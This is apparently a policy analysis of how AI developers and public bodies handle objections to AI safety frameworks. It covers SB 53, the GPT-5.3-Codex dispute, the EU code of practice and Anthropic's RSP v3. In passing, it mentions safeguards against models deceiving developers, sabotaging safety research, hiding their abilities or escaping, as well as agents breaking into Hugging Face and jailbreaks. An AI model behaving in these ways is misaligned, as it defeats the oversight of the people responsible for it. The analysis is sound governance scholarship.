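| Who proposes changes? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, certain senior officers or executive leadership |
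| Who approves them? | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No approver named; a board committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland oversee material updates |
| When must the public see them? | By the day they take effect | Within 30 days of a material update |
| What goes in the change log? | The differences from the previous version | The changes, with justifications for material updates |
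| Must the company ask outsiders about changes? | No | No |
| Must it reply to their objections? | No | No |

Anthropic's rule on timing is better than OpenAI's, which would let OpenAI replace a safeguard and publish the new text four weeks later. In the meantime, critics might accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule that no longer existed. OpenAI has the better rule on giving reasons, because Anthropic's clause requires only a record of the differences, though Anthropic usually explains them in its log too. Other companies of this size, such as Google and Meta, must meet California's minimum regardless of their own clauses.

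OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders on assessing risks and safeguards, rather than on rewriting the framework. Its lawyers consider changes in the law, new model capabilities, incidents and industry practice when deciding whether the framework needs a new assessment. That list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include criticism. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year to check that it has followed its policy's main procedures. The procedure for changing the policy doesn't include a comment period, so a reviewer would have little basis for faulting Anthropic for skipping one.

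Both companies also separate their best-known policy from the document they use to comply with the law. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic has "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53. If a court accepted this division, either company could revise its main policy without having to justify the change publicly under SB 53, and breaking that policy would not by itself lead to a penalty.

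A court might not accept it, though. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes both main policies well. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies no matter which document they appear in.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

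Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself. The framework called for safeguards against a High cyber model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

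OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and told Nolan that tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this.

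OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it also announced the first model the rule applied to. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the framework required the safeguards for any internal use of a High cyber model, even one without long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

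Critics didn't accept that the rule needed clarifying. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy anyway, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

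OpenAI's system card gives some support to the last point. The company admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). This result makes OpenAI's conclusion less secure, though it doesn't prove that the model could have worked for so long without human direction.

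OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own interpretation. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checks the model's actions only after the fact, would not have met the standard for those safeguards.

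OpenAI's interpretation does make practical sense, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape or to sabotage research successfully. OpenAI also published that interpretation before anyone accused it of a violation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), US courts defer to a federal agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation is reasonable and reflects the agency's considered judgement. No court has to extend that deference to a company, but if one did, OpenAI would first have to show that Calvin was wrong about the text.

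OpenAI could violate SB 53 even if it misread its own framework in good faith. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would help if California accused the company of misleading the public about its compliance. But the exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court might set a lower penalty for an honest misreading.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing its framework first. SB 53 would have let it adopt the narrower rule, release the model the next day and publish a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law gives developers much more reason to keep their frameworks accurate than to keep them strict.

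The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. The critics had taken their objection to the only official who could enforce SB 53, and they couldn't find out whether the office was considering it.

Calvin and Johnston made a more serious accusation in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before continuing. Both questions were specific, and OpenAI could have answered them in a paragraph, but SB 53 gave Calvin no right to a reply.

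### Consumer and investor protection

Older laws can also make a published promise enforceable. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including companies that no law had required to publish one. It could also use it against a developer that broke its own safety framework, if it showed that the framework mattered to customers' choices.

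One of the FTC's privacy cases concerned a revised policy. Gateway Learning, which sold reading products under the name Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It then began renting it out, and later rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one, and deceptively by not telling customers about the change, though it had promised to. Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

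An AI developer that promised a comment period and then skipped it could face the same kind of deception claim. The case would be harder to use against a developer that only weakened a safeguard for future models, because Gateway's customers had already handed over their information, whereas someone who dislikes an AI company's new policy can usually stop using its products.

A company can also be sued over its replies to critics. When campaigners accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' Asian factories in the 1990s, it defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. An activist, Marc Kasky, sued, alleging that some of these statements were false. California's Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that the replies were commercial speech, so the state's false advertising laws could apply to them. The parties settled before any trial on whether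 the statements were true. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under those laws have had to show that they lost money or property.

An AI developer takes a legal risk by giving a detailed reply, which should make the reply somewhat more believable. But that risk gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend a vague reply or none, and unlike a federal agency, the company is free to take that advice.

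Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, which can include safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders claimed that the company had misled them about its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. Vaguer promises are harder to enforce. In 2017 a federal appeals court called codes of ethics "inherently aspirational" when it rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing one that its chief executive then broke.

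An AI framework usually contains both kinds of statement. If Anthropic missed its deadline for publishing a new version of its policy, that would be easy to show. But the company describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also says it will continually update the policy, so an investor could hardly claim to have expected the text to stay the same.

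Anthropic's share filing reportedly mentions a possible further update to the policy. US law makes a company liable for important false statements in the registration document for a share offering, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. The legal protection that companies normally get for forecasts doesn't cover a first public offering. Anthropic therefore has good reason to describe its safeguards accurately in the filing and to warn investors that they may change.

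Investors, however, can recover only money they have lost. If a company weakened a safeguard and its share price rose, shareholders would have no losses to recover, and the people exposed to the extra risk would have no claim under these laws.

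## How have public bodies handled objections when writing AI safety guidance?

Public bodies sometimes invite comments on AI safety guidance when no court could make them respond to them, much like a developer consulting on its own framework. In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission did this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidance on misuse, and a group of experts for a report to California's governor. All three revised their drafts after hearing from the public, but objectors usually had to compare versions to find out what had happened to a particular point.

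### How the European code took shape

The AI Act gave the Commission's AI Office the job of producing a code that would turn the law's general duties into detailed measures. The office didn't have to involve the public. The European Parliament's research service points out that the Act says only that the office "may" encourage stakeholders to take part (EPRS, 2025).

The office involved far more people than it had to. It opened a consultation on 30 July 2024, received about 430 submissions, and appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Euronews (2025) put the number of other participants at about 1,000, and Gil Gasiola (2025) put it at more than 1,400. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by campaigners against corporate lobbying, mentions over 1,000 expressions of interest but only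 about 400 organisations, so the totals probably measure different things.

The chairs published three drafts before the final text. The table shows how much written feedback the Commission has on file for each draft and how the chairs treated one disputed risk, large-scale discrimination.

| Version | Published | Written feedback (approximate) | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 forms | On the list of risks that providers must assess |
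| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 229 general forms, 150 on risk assessment | Still on the list, but the chairs raise it as an open question |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 158 general forms, 107 on risk assessment | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | Not on the mandatory list, but providers must look for other systemic risks |

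The chairs summarised their main revisions in general terms when they released each draft. They called the feedback "insightful and instructive" in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but they don't appear to have published a list of the suggestions they rejected.

The comments were also hard to get. In December 2025, a researcher asked the Commission for the names of participants and their feedback. The Commission missed its extended deadline, then asked the researcher to limit the request to 15 documents, although it held well over a thousand submissions. It later sent several batches of attachments.

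### One disputed risk, draft by draft

An AI model could discriminate on a large scale if, for instance, thousands of employers used it to screen job applicants and it marked down applicants from the same ethnic group every time. In the first two drafts, the chairs treated this as a systemic risk, which providers would have to assess and reduce alongside risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human control.

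A group of model providers wanted discrimination removed. Their confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* argued that discrimination isn't specific to a model's most powerful capabilities, and that it depends so heavily on how the model is deployed that it is especially difficult to measure in the model itself. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which supports the companies' argument, but it also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic, which supports the other side.

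In the third draft, providers had to assess discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that developers don't directly know about many of the ways other businesses use their models, so those businesses should be responsible for any uses that infringe human rights.

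This is a proper reason that addresses the dispute. But harmful manipulation also depends on how people use a model, and the chairs kept it on the mandatory list. They could perhaps have answered that a developer can test a model's persuasiveness before release but can't test a hiring tool that someone else has yet to build. If a commenter had raised this point in a US rulemaking, the agency would probably have had to give such an answer.

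Civil society groups objected to the change straight away in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The letter was *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. The groups protested that the third draft had made it voluntary to take measures against fundamental rights risks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern".

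The final code was a compromise. The chairs didn't put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers must also list other potential systemic risks from their model, considering a broad set of factors. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, claimed in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He also said that "model providers obtained important concessions". The groups behind the letter could fairly count their objection as partly accepted, but they had to infer this themselves.

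Corporate Europe Observatory was more suspicious. It wrote of the third draft that the "tech giants got their way", and noted that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change in identical words. But in their joint paper, the companies attributed the suggestion to an open question on the chairs' own feedback form, so the chairs may have had doubts before they read the companies' comments on the second draft. The joint paper could also explain the identical wording.

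The companies did not get everything they asked for, either. They wanted to delete the rules on protecting stored model weights, but the final code still contains such rules. They also asked the chairs to drop regular assessments of whether a company is following its framework, or at least to require them every year instead of every six months. The chairs kept the assessments and required at least one every 12 months. Outsiders can make these comparisons only because someone filed the paper, which is marked "CONFIDENTIAL" on every page, in the German parliament's public lobby register.

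### Complaints from both sides

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl made the opposite complaint. Both complaints had merit, because Google was counting participants while the campaigners were looking at what each participant could do.

Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, but about 350 other organisations could not. The campaigners' sources said the organisers never circulated minutes of those workshops, despite a commitment to do so. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third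 draft, and van der Geest recalled being told that only minor changes were still possible.

Much of this comes from anonymous sources talking to a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. But the denial is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission could have made a better defence by arguing that the code is voluntary, so the chairs had to learn what providers could carry out and would be willing to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act didn't require it to do.

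That defence is weaker for the last stage. Participants submitted their final comments at the end of March 2025, and the chairs then worked on the text in private for more than three months. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, claimed that leading US companies had one-to-one meetings during the process and exclusive access to the latest version. If so, they could object to wording that nobody else had seen. The Commission could have held such meetings and still published the minutes and the text.

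The companies also complained that the drafts were too burdensome. In their joint paper, they objected to the scale, frequency and redundancy of the reporting, and to provisions that they thought went beyond the AI Act. They said that giving outside evaluators access to the inner workings of their models would be a "red line". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

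Virkkunen responded publicly at a summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the code. She promised that it would not create "any extra burden". She might have meant no burden beyond what the Act already imposed, which was roughly what the companies were asking for. Either way, the supposedly independent chairs were still working on the third draft, so someone who had spent the Christmas holidays arguing for a stricter safeguard could reasonably wonder whether it was still being considered.

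### Going to the Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman can question an institution and inspect its files but can't order it to change a decision. In a case about how the EU develops technical standards for AI, Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, told the Commission to answer her questions in writing and said she intended to publish its reply. She also asked to inspect documents by 27 October 2025, on the understanding that she would not disclose confidential ones without the Commission's agreement. More than a year later, she asked the Commission to be more open about that work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

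In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to her about consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting of the code. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The campaigners' sources said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. A biased summary could keep an objection from reaching anyone with the power to act on it, though the campaigners gave no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

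Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports the groups' claim that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. The Ombudsman may not have given them much more of a response. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes the three AI inquiries her office had open in May 2026, and the groups' case was not among them. The office has around 75 staff and received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, partly because chatbots were sending people to it.

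Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, raised a narrower objection. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that on 29 July 2025 Lagodinsky asked Virkkunen to deal with this when the Commission assessed whether the code was adequate. Three days later the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*).

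The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The chairs could have rewritten the clause, but they had finished their work, so nobody was left to deal with his objection. He complained to the Ombudsman in October (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*).

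In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman rightly asked the Commission to address the energy rules themselves and to clarify why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the code. On 8 October 2026 she closed what appears to be the same inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the result as encouragement to the Commission. By then Lagodinsky had waited more than 14 months since his first letter, and the Commission remained free to ignore the Ombudsman.

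The Ombudsman has no authority over private companies, so she could not investigate how Anthropic or OpenAI handled an objection to its own framework.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. The draft recommended ways for developers to prevent misuse of their models, such as building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It covered many of the same topics as a safety framework, including how to anticipate misuse, test for it and prevent model theft. The guidance was voluntary, so NIST didn't have to go through notice and comment, but it accepted comments for about six weeks.

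NIST received more than 70 comments and published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST added more detail on testing models and new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The new draft said more about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of open models can't monitor users or withdraw a model once people have copied it, so they may be unable to follow advice written for a company that runs its own service.

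NIST announced these changes with the new draft, so a commenter who had asked for more on open models could see that NIST had responded and check the new wording. Someone whose suggestion NIST had rejected would have learned much less, because the summary covered what had changed and NIST does not appear to have replied to comments individually. They could raise the point again in the second round, which ran until 15 March. A court would probably have refused to hear a challenge because the guidance was not binding.

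The people who commented in that second round may never get an answer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out, and in June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In practice, it has deferred the outstanding objections indefinitely, without formally rejecting them or announcing the deferral. A developer could do the same if it announced a consultation on a draft and then lost interest.

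### California's expert group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li led the group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and accepted feedback on it for three weeks.

CDT praised much of the draft and asked for specific changes. The drafting group had called for developers to be open about their safeguards. CDT also wanted developers to disclose how they decide that a risk is low enough to release a model, and how they would respond if something went wrong. It pointed out that the draft did not cover risk assessments by independent outsiders before a model's release, and asked the group to consider how to encourage them. It also thought developers should publish test results in enough detail for experts to repeat the tests, because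 a bare rating of "low" or "medium" gives researchers almost nothing to check.

CDT's most original suggestion was that developers should report safety information at regular intervals, in addition to publishing it with a major new model, as they usually do. Developers increasingly release a series of small updates, each of which may be too minor to need its own report, but which together can change a model considerably.

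The group revised its report after the feedback period and published the final version on 17 June 2025, but it doesn't appear to have recorded what it did with each submission. Comparing the two versions only partly shows how the comments affected the report, because the group also had other reasons to make changes. For instance, it wrote that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since March. AI companies had released new models in the meantime, so the group could have added this even if nobody had commented.

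SB 53, which California passed that September, drew on the report and gives a rough idea of how CDT's suggestions fared. Large developers must describe their internal governance, but they don't have to commission the outside assessments that CDT wanted to encourage. They must publish a report with each new model and normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This partly meets CDT's suggestion of regular reporting, though the public doesn't see the summaries. CDT can't tell from this whether its letter made a difference, since legislators could have taken the same ideas from somewhere else.

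The experts were only advisers, so CDT had no decision to appeal. But it could raise the same points with the legislature, which was still working on the bill.

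## How did Anthropic answer objections to the 2026 rewrite of its policy?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a draft before it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so outsiders had no comment rounds like those the European Commission and NIST ran. It released version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect, with an announcement explaining its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long essay with a question-and-answer section. The essay gave his own views and not the company's, but most of the answers that critics got came from him.

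### What version 2.2 promised

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, mainly protects against people with modest resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. If a model needed these safeguards, Anthropic had to have them in place before deploying or even storing it. If it couldn't do this immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The research organisation GovAI took this to imply that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

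The promise had an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, but it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

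Anthropic had left ASL-4 and the levels above it mostly undefined. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that the company would eventually have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way for Anthropic to have such security ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

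### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the company's ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment. It moved most of the stronger measures, including security against state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards.

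Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
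| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Outside these cases, Anthropic can continue even if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world. If it justifies this partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, it must describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if this reasoning plays a major part in the decision.

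### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was the collective action problem created by less careful competitors. It added in its announcement that it had expected thresholds to produce clearer evidence than they did. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to do that, particularly when US politics was turning against regulation.

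Karnofsky gave another reason, which the company left out of its announcement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at great cost to the business, so he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation to do so.

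Anthropic had a difficult call to make shortly before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold. It also dropped the promise attached to it, which was to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. (It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered similar ground.)

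Karnofsky would probably say this threshold was distorting the company's judgement, while a suspicious reader might think Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross. The timing fits both explanations. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so Anthropic can't have started it in response to Opus 4.6.

### Who saw the rewrite before the public did?

Karnofsky mentions getting private feedback on previews of the policy, including many questions about how particular audiences would react to the news. He does not name the people who gave it or say whether any of them worked outside Anthropic. In its announcement, the company does not mention consulting anyone.

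Some people therefore had a chance to object early, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed anything in response. In the essay, Karnofsky answered questions he seems to have expected from critics, including whether the rewrite would start a race to the bottom and why Anthropic couldn't have waited until the last possible moment. But Anthropic had already decided by the time the public could read his answers.

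### Whether people had relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, objected that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy very differently. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. When Habryka asked them about what he saw as an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI, they told him that the policy, unlike any such vague promise, was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

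Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Replying to commenters, he guessed that there was some truth in the claims that people had relied on promises. But he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it.

Karnofsky also defended his own record. A commenter quoted an earlier paper in which he described companies delaying AI development if their safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky pointed to a later passage where he suggested that companies could stop following their commitments if a less careful developer was close to overtaking them. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky's own statements had been fine, but his complaint was about the other employees, whom Karnofsky could not answer for.

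Critics had quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who argued that they had taken it out of context. He had been replying to a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and had said that it did. In his view, Anthropic could state its conditions clearly and still change them later. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

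Karnofsky responded to that kind of complaint by saying that the rewrite had taken a year of hard work, so "anytime" was hardly accurate. His response has some force, because a promise that takes a year to withdraw will at least outlast short-term pressure. But many of the people who now felt misled were outside the company. They saw none of that year's work, and the resistance came from inside.

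Anthropic's own description of its earlier policy partly supports the critics' account of what it originally promised. The introduction to version 3.0 describes the previous policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is much closer to what Habryka says he heard than to the conditional promise in the footnote. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, acknowledged the misleading impression, but the company does not appear to have addressed what its employees told people or explained why it let the impression stand.

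### Whether the new goals bind less

The blogger Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". He saw nothing in Anthropic's plans that was likely to constrain it in an important way. He thought the most important commitments were the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the chance for senior figures to veto big advances in capability.

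Karnofsky accepted much of this. He agreed that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to write good reports or set good goals, but said the policy didn't have to. He thought the old policy had worked mainly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly declared a goal, and anyone who put that goal at risk would meet resistance from colleagues. If Anthropic misses a goal on its Roadmap, he expects public embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews to give people enough reason to try harder next time.

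Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. The company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to build the classifiers into its products, other staff had to handle complaints about harmless questions being blocked, and the companies that resell Claude had to run them too. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like its policy.

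The example is convincing evidence that a framework can change what a company does, but weaker evidence for the new version, because Anthropic built those defences when missing the target could, at least in theory, have stopped it from releasing a model. Nobody can tell from this case how much of the effort came from that threat rather than from the public goal. Karnofsky called it an open question whether the Roadmap would be as powerful.

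Early results don't settle the question either. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. A company could meet both goals in a few weeks. Anthropic has since replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

GovAI suggested some promises that would not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or require the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. Karnofsky argues against rigid promises in general because a company may later find them wasteful or even harmful. This is a reasonable objection to a staffing minimum, since Anthropic might find a better use for those people. It is a much weaker objection to a board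 vote, which wouldn't commit the company to any particular decision. Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic appears to have responded to GovAI's suggestions.

GovAI also noticed that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and that Anthropic did not explain why. GovAI guessed that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. That may well be right, but a reader who disagrees has no reasoning to respond to.

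### Whether competition could excuse any retreat

In its argument about competition, Anthropic assumes that it will remain one of the careful developers. One commenter pointed out that a careful company can stop being careful, and argued that a cautious developer no longer deserves to be called cautious if it drops its restrictions to keep up with an incautious one.

Karnofsky replied to this kind of worry in his essay, writing that Anthropic was not announcing that it would continue whatever the risk, and that it would have to explain itself in a Risk Report if it went ahead with high-risk models. He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by pressing on. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that pausing under current conditions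 would make Anthropic look alarmist while helping its rivals raise money and recruit.

This is a good argument against pausing alone in early 2026, but it has no limit, because competitors are likely to exist at every level of danger. A Risk Report makes Anthropic explain a dangerous decision but doesn't prevent it. Karnofsky accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, and he said he might turn a private document describing them into a public piece. He doubted that anyone could define the circumstances precisely enough for a commitment, but even an outline would have given critics something to hold the company to.

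The promises about competitors don't provide the limit either. Suppose three companies that have all adopted Anthropic's rules develop highly capable models at about the same time. None has a lead, so the rule about delaying to use a lead doesn't apply. The other rule requires a company to match its competitors' safety only if all of them can show that their models are safe. If two of the companies can show this, the third has to match them. But if only one can, neither of the other two has to delay, because each has a competitor that can't show its model is safe. Karnofsky conceded that these promises signal what Anthropic intends and don't solve the coordination problem.

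One commenter asked Karnofsky whether he believed Anthropic would go ahead regardless of risk and wasn't willing to say so in the policy. The question was fair, because he had also written that he didn't expect any leading company to pause or slow down significantly on the basis of such a policy. The two statements are compatible if a company might pause for some other reason, but he does not appear to have answered the commenter directly.

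Another commenter challenged his claim that no regulation comes close to requiring companies to pause. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The commenter acknowledged that companies would make this judgement using their own frameworks, which limits how much the code restrains them. Still, the code may give Anthropic a legal reason to stop in some cases where its own policy no longer does. This objection also seems to have gone unanswered.

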